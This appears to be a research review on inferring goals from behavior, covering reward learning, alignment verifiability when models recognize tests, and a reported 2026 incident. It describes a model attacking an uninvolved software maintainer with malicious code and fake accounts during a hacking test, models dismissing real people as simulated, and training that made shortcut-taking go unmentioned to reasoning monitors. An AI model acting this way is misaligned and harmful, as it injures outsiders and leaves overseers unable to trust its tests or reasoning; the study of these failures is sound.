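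Combining two kinds of evidence always helps if each can distinguish some goals that the other can't. But Skalse and colleagues find that, within one environment, most kinds of evidence leave similar ambiguities, so evidence from several environments may help more.

The main advantage of comparisons for options no human has had is that people can judge things they could never do themselves. Dana can't demonstrate what she thinks of the walking club, but she can watch a video of it and say whether she would like it. This works only if she understands what she is seeing.

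### When evaluators are wrong about what happened

In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it had grasped the ball, and the evaluators approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened. An observer who knew about the illusion could then conclude that the evaluator values grasping the ball, and would not reward the hand for blocking the view of it.

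In this model, each outcome has a list of features, such as how simple a piece of code is. The evaluator's true value for an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. Her feedback is the same weighted sum, but uses the features she believes the outcome has. The observer knows her beliefs and her feedback but not her weights. The remaining ambiguity is the set of changes to the weights that would leave her feedback the same but change the true value of some outcome. There is no ambiguity if the feature lists she believes in can be added, subtracted and scaled to produce the true feature list of every possible outcome.

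In one example, an evaluator judges code by four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She rates four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security flaw. Her feedback determines the weights of the other three features but not the weight of security flaws, so a learner could conclude that she likes them. If she also rates a piece of code whose flaw she does notice, her feedback determines that weight too. Suppose she gives 5 to the code with the hidden flaw and −15 to code that differs only in that she sees its flaw. The flaw then has a weight of −20, and the code she rated 5 is really worth −15 to her.

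The calculation depends on knowing that she missed the first flaw. A learner that had only the original four pieces and assumed that she saw everything would reach a unique but wrong answer. It would conclude that security flaws have a weight of exactly zero, because the flawed code got the same score as sound code would have.

Observers will rarely know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity. A broader model can leave more ambiguity than the true one, so the observer may need more feedback. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but haven't tested this in practice.

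### How serious the limits are

There are good reasons to think that strong assumptions and varied evidence are enough in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies to observers without normative assumptions, and people make such assumptions all the time. In Lang and Forré's examples, one more piece of code or one known relationship between two weights removes the ambiguity. A large number of possible goals need not be an obstacle either. Earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer possible rewards, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales to games with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Learning from human comparisons has also become a standard way to train language models.

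These successes are weaker evidence about options that nobody has tried or can easily judge. In their paper on worst cases, Lazzati and Metelli observe that reward learning has succeeded mainly in imitation and reward design, and they attribute its limited use elsewhere to ambiguity. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard behavioral models are well known to be wrong in most applications. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which language models trained on human feedback misled evaluators who lacked time or expertise into thinking the models had done better than they had.

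The strongest reason for concern is that an optimizer picks the option its learned goal rates highest, which makes it likely to pick one the goal overrates. Suppose one option in a hundred has a defect that the learned goal mistakes for a great benefit. A system that picks at random gets a defective option 1% of the time, but an optimizer gets one whenever one is available. This happens about 10% of the time with 10 options and 63% of the time with 100. With 1,000 options it happens almost every time, even though the learned goal is right about 99% of them.

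More evidence can reduce the share of such options. If only one in 10,000 is defective, a system that searches 1,000 options picks a defective one only about 10% of the time. If it can later search 100,000, it will again pick one almost every time. Strong assumptions and varied evidence are therefore enough only if the learned goal improves faster than the system's ability to find new options. Asking people about the options the learned goal rates highest would help most, as long as they can recognize the defects.

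## Judging an AI system's goals from tests

An AI system trained on human judgments doesn't necessarily learn the goal those judgments were meant to reward, just as the CoinRun agent didn't learn to pursue the coin. Developers therefore test trained systems to infer their goals. Evaluators usually compare a few explanations for what a system did, so the most useful measure here is how many of them the results don't rule out. Unlike the mice and couriers in the earlier examples, an AI system may also recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior.

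### Hypotheses that no test can separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, treats this as a problem of identifiability. A hypothesis θ about a system's goals can be a reward function, a preference ordering or a set of rules. It implies a policy π_θ(a|h, z), where h is the interaction so far and z is any information the system has about whether it is in a test. A slight difference in how test questions tend to be worded would count. A test E is a finite procedure that produces a dataset D. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under E if they make every possible dataset equally probable:

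$$\theta \sim_E \theta' \iff P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \;\text{ for every } D$$

This relation sorts hypotheses into classes, much as conditional independences sort causal graphs. Evaluators can learn only which class contains the true hypothesis, however often they repeat the test. Santos-Grueiro calls a hypothesis verifiable if it is alone in its class.

Suppose one hypothesis is that an assistant always refuses dangerous requests, and another is that it refuses them only in tests. According to Santos-Grueiro's Theorem 1, no analysis of test results can separate two hypotheses that imply the same policy throughout the test and different policies elsewhere, because identical policies produce identical data.

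The theorem therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that such a pair of hypotheses exists. Santos-Grueiro considers this realistic for reward functions over large state spaces, where the tested situations don't determine the rest, but doesn't claim that it holds for every way of describing alignment. The theorem would not apply to an observer who had good reason to exclude the second hypothesis in advance.

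The theorem would hold even if the system couldn't recognize tests, because two hypotheses can differ in situations that the test leaves out. Adding those situations to the test may not solve the problem if the system can tell the test version from the real one, since its behavior in the test may still not show what it would do in reality.

But a system that recognizes most tests will still give itself away eventually. Suppose a system misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognize a test, and never when it does. The table shows how many independent tests give a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once:

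| Share of tests it recognizes | Misbehavior per test | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 29 |
| 90% | 1% | 299 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 100% | 0% | No number is enough |

Santos-Grueiro leaves such cases of partial recognition to future work. The paper also defines verification more strictly than most developers need, because they don't have to find the true hypothesis if every hypothesis in its class leads to acceptable behavior after release. Santos-Grueiro accepts that stricter tests can shrink the class, and rejects the conclusions that testing is useless or that good behavior implies deception.

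### An attack replayed with different facts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it had access to the real internet. In the most serious run, it attacked the maintainer of a real software project, who had nothing to do with the test, by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

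Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". It may have had an acceptable goal and a false world model in which these people were characters in the exercise, or it may have had a goal that gave no weight to harming them. Both explanations predict the attack, but they predict different behavior if the model knows that the people are real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between the explanations by changing what the model knew. During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainers were not authorized targets, and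 that the attack would affect real people.

The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 samples for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 samples. If the samples are independent, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 89%. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. These counts include preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

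A mistake about who was real therefore doesn't explain the attack well, at least if the model's answers reflect the beliefs it acted on. A desire to get the data by any means doesn't explain it well either. One of the 16 clarifications was that nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not lead to the data. An agent that wanted only the data and believed this clarification would have tried something else.

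Järviniemi and colleagues favor a third explanation, that the model reaches whatever conclusion makes it acceptable to carry on with its task. They call this "motivated reasoning." They identified 15 types of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common type, models cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file.

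As its attack went on, the model also described the maintainer as simulated more often, even with all 16 clarifications. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in these 25 runs. In 18 runs it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test, and in only one it found evidence for a link.

If this explanation is right, the model's beliefs depend partly on its goals. Giving an agent a fact and inferring its goal from what it does next is then less reliable, because the agent may explain the fact away.

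Other explanations remain. Training may have taught Mythos 5 to answer direct questions well without teaching it to behave well during long tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues say they would need details of the training to check this. The edited summary still listed steps of the attack as things to do next, so the model may just have been following its own plan. Removing those steps would help test this. The model may also have suspected that the replay was a simulation, but it raised this possibility in only 9% of runs.

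### Two clean records

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and what reason it mainly gave in its written reasoning when it didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
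| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

All eight often investigated outsiders, but that reveals little, like other early steps that serve many goals.

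GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean record for different reasons. If only practical obstacles stopped GPT-5.5, a model with the same goals and more options might attack. Consistent with this, attack rates rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability may partly explain the increases. Capability can't explain the low rates of Anthropic's later models, which are no less capable.

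Those low rates may mean that Anthropic's newer models have better goals, or that they are better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. The results don't show which explanation is right, and UK AISI reports the same difficulty with its tests of whether models would undermine safety research.

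GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem, in that it might attack less often in a real challenge than in the test, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behavior in simulations as important evidence, because models also make such statements when they are wrong. Mythos 5, for example, called its targets simulated when they were real people. In 0.76% of its internal use of a model, OpenAI found signs that the model thought it was in a simulation.

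### What written reasoning adds

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had clean records, and their written reasoning revealed a difference that their actions alone could not. But written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what drives the behavior. In the replays of the July incident, models explicitly considered possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other attack runs, a monitor checking the reasoning for signs that the model knowingly accepted harm would find none.

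A model's reasoning can also make a harmful action look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident, because the model had convinced itself that its actions were justified.

Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, and looked for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%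 to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the decline.

Suppose that one solution in ten takes a shortcut and that the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions one. If the monitor finds no mention of a shortcut in the reasoning, the chance that the solution contains one is 1.2% at the start of the run and 3.9% at the end. The absence of a mention therefore provides 3.2 bits of evidence against a shortcut at the start, but only 1.5 bits at the end.

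A mention of a shortcut in a model's reasoning is still strong evidence that the model took one. But the training weakened the evidence from reasoning that mentions no shortcut, which developers rely on to conclude that a model is safe.

### Evidence from inside the model

Internal representations may show what a system can't or doesn't put into words. Such evidence suggested that the CoinRun agent didn't represent the coin at all. Finding a representation is less conclusive than finding none, because the same representation can serve different goals. A model needs to represent the maintainer as a real person both to avoid harming him and to deceive him effectively.

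Santos-Grueiro raises a similar problem for attempts to detect alignment from a model's internal activity. A pattern of activity that accompanies good behavior may reflect skill at the task or a habit of refusing certain requests rather than a goal.

Another approach is to train a classifier on examples. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained some models with sparse feedback and others with dense feedback. They treated the models trained with sparse feedback as goal-directed, and trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups using the models' internal activity. Such a classifier can detect the difference it was trained on, but it is a further assumption that this difference amounts to having a goal.

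Researchers can check a method for finding goals by planting a known goal in a model and seeing whether the method recovers it. How far to trust the method also depends on how often it gives false alarms. Suppose a method finds 75% of planted goals and wrongly reports such a goal in 10% of models without one. If one model in a hundred has the goal, only about 7% of the method's reports are correct. A report still makes the goal seven times as likely as before, so it is a good reason to investigate further. Planted goals may also be easier to find than goals that develop during ordinary training, in which case the method would miss more than a quarter of the goals that develop that way.

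### A language model as a softmax agent

A language model is an unusually convenient subject for inverse reinforcement learning. It writes text in small units called tokens, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The result of each action is certain, because the model adds the token to the end of the text. An observer with access to the model can read the exact probability of every token instead of estimating it from repeated choices.

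If we treat a complete response y to a prompt x as one item on a menu, the softmax formula gives its reward up to a constant:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log P(y \mid x) + c(x)$$

Each prompt has one unknown constant c(x), however many responses are possible. If one response is 100 times as likely as another, its reward is 4.6λ higher.

This reward mostly reflects habit. Language models first learn to imitate human text, so a common phrase may have a high probability because people use it often, not because later training rewarded it. Suppose the later training maximizes reward minus λ times a measure of how far the model departs from its earlier version. At the optimum, the reward is

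$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 1% to 8% and lowers that of another from 2% to 1%. The first response's reward is then 2.8λ higher than the second's. Calculating this requires the model from both before and after training, and the result describes what the training appears to have favored. It is exact only if the training reached its optimum, which real training rarely does.

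If the reward can attach to individual tokens instead of whole responses, much more about it stays undetermined, because potential shaping adds one free dimension for every unfinished text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and three-token responses, a single prompt has about 2.5 billion unfinished texts. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state removed nearly all of this ambiguity in the corridor, but it removes almost none here. The corridor's squares could be reached from one another in several ways, but each text can be produced in only one way, so the model's choices compare only texts that differ in their last token.

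Applying these formulas to behavior in general also requires assuming that the model would respond the same way outside the test. Santos-Grueiro points out that inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes agents don't adjust their behavior to the evaluation. A reward inferred from a model that recognizes tests may be correct for test prompts and wrong for others. The earlier work that inferred language models' preferences from games about shared resources relies on the same assumption.

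### Is there a goal to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard dispute the assumption behind all these methods, that a system has a goal and the difficulty lies in finding it. They argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any measurement only shows how well a formal model chosen by the observer fits the system.

One argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each added condition gives another candidate goal, and nothing in the mouse's behavior determines where the list should stop.

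They also describe mazes in which a measure based on behavior fails. In a maze without cheese, no strategy gets cheese more often than wandering at random, so MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score is always zero and can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't.

A third argument involves two mice that can see each other's actions. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other is thinking, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Models that avoid this by treating the other mouse as part of the environment may predict badly. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore suggest studying how goal-directed behavior emerges among interacting agents in simulations, instead of starting from goals inside each agent.

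One reply is that attributing a goal to a system only has to help predict what it will do. MacDermott and colleagues define goal-directedness this way, and two observers who agree on the candidate goals and the environment will calculate the same score. They choose the candidates, but they can test whether a finer distinction matters. For example, to learn whether a tennis player is trying to win or to win quickly, they can watch what she does when a slower style of play would improve her chances. They can likewise put cheese back into the empty maze.

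This reply seems right about goals that make different predictions in situations the observer can create. It also shows why Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about fine descriptions matters in practice. The distinctions an observer leaves out because they made no difference in the tests may matter when the system gains new options.

The replays of the July incident show that a hypothesis can predict a model's behavior well without establishing its goal. If Mythos 5 avoids whatever it describes as harmful, it should usually have stopped once it had all 16 clarifications, but it never did so without an explicit prohibition in its notes. A second hypothesis, that it continues with its plan unless its notes explicitly forbid this, is right in 47 of the 50 samples with all 16 clarifications, half of which also included the prohibition. But this hypothesis was chosen to fit these results, and it doesn't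 predict which plan the model would form if it had other ways to get the data.
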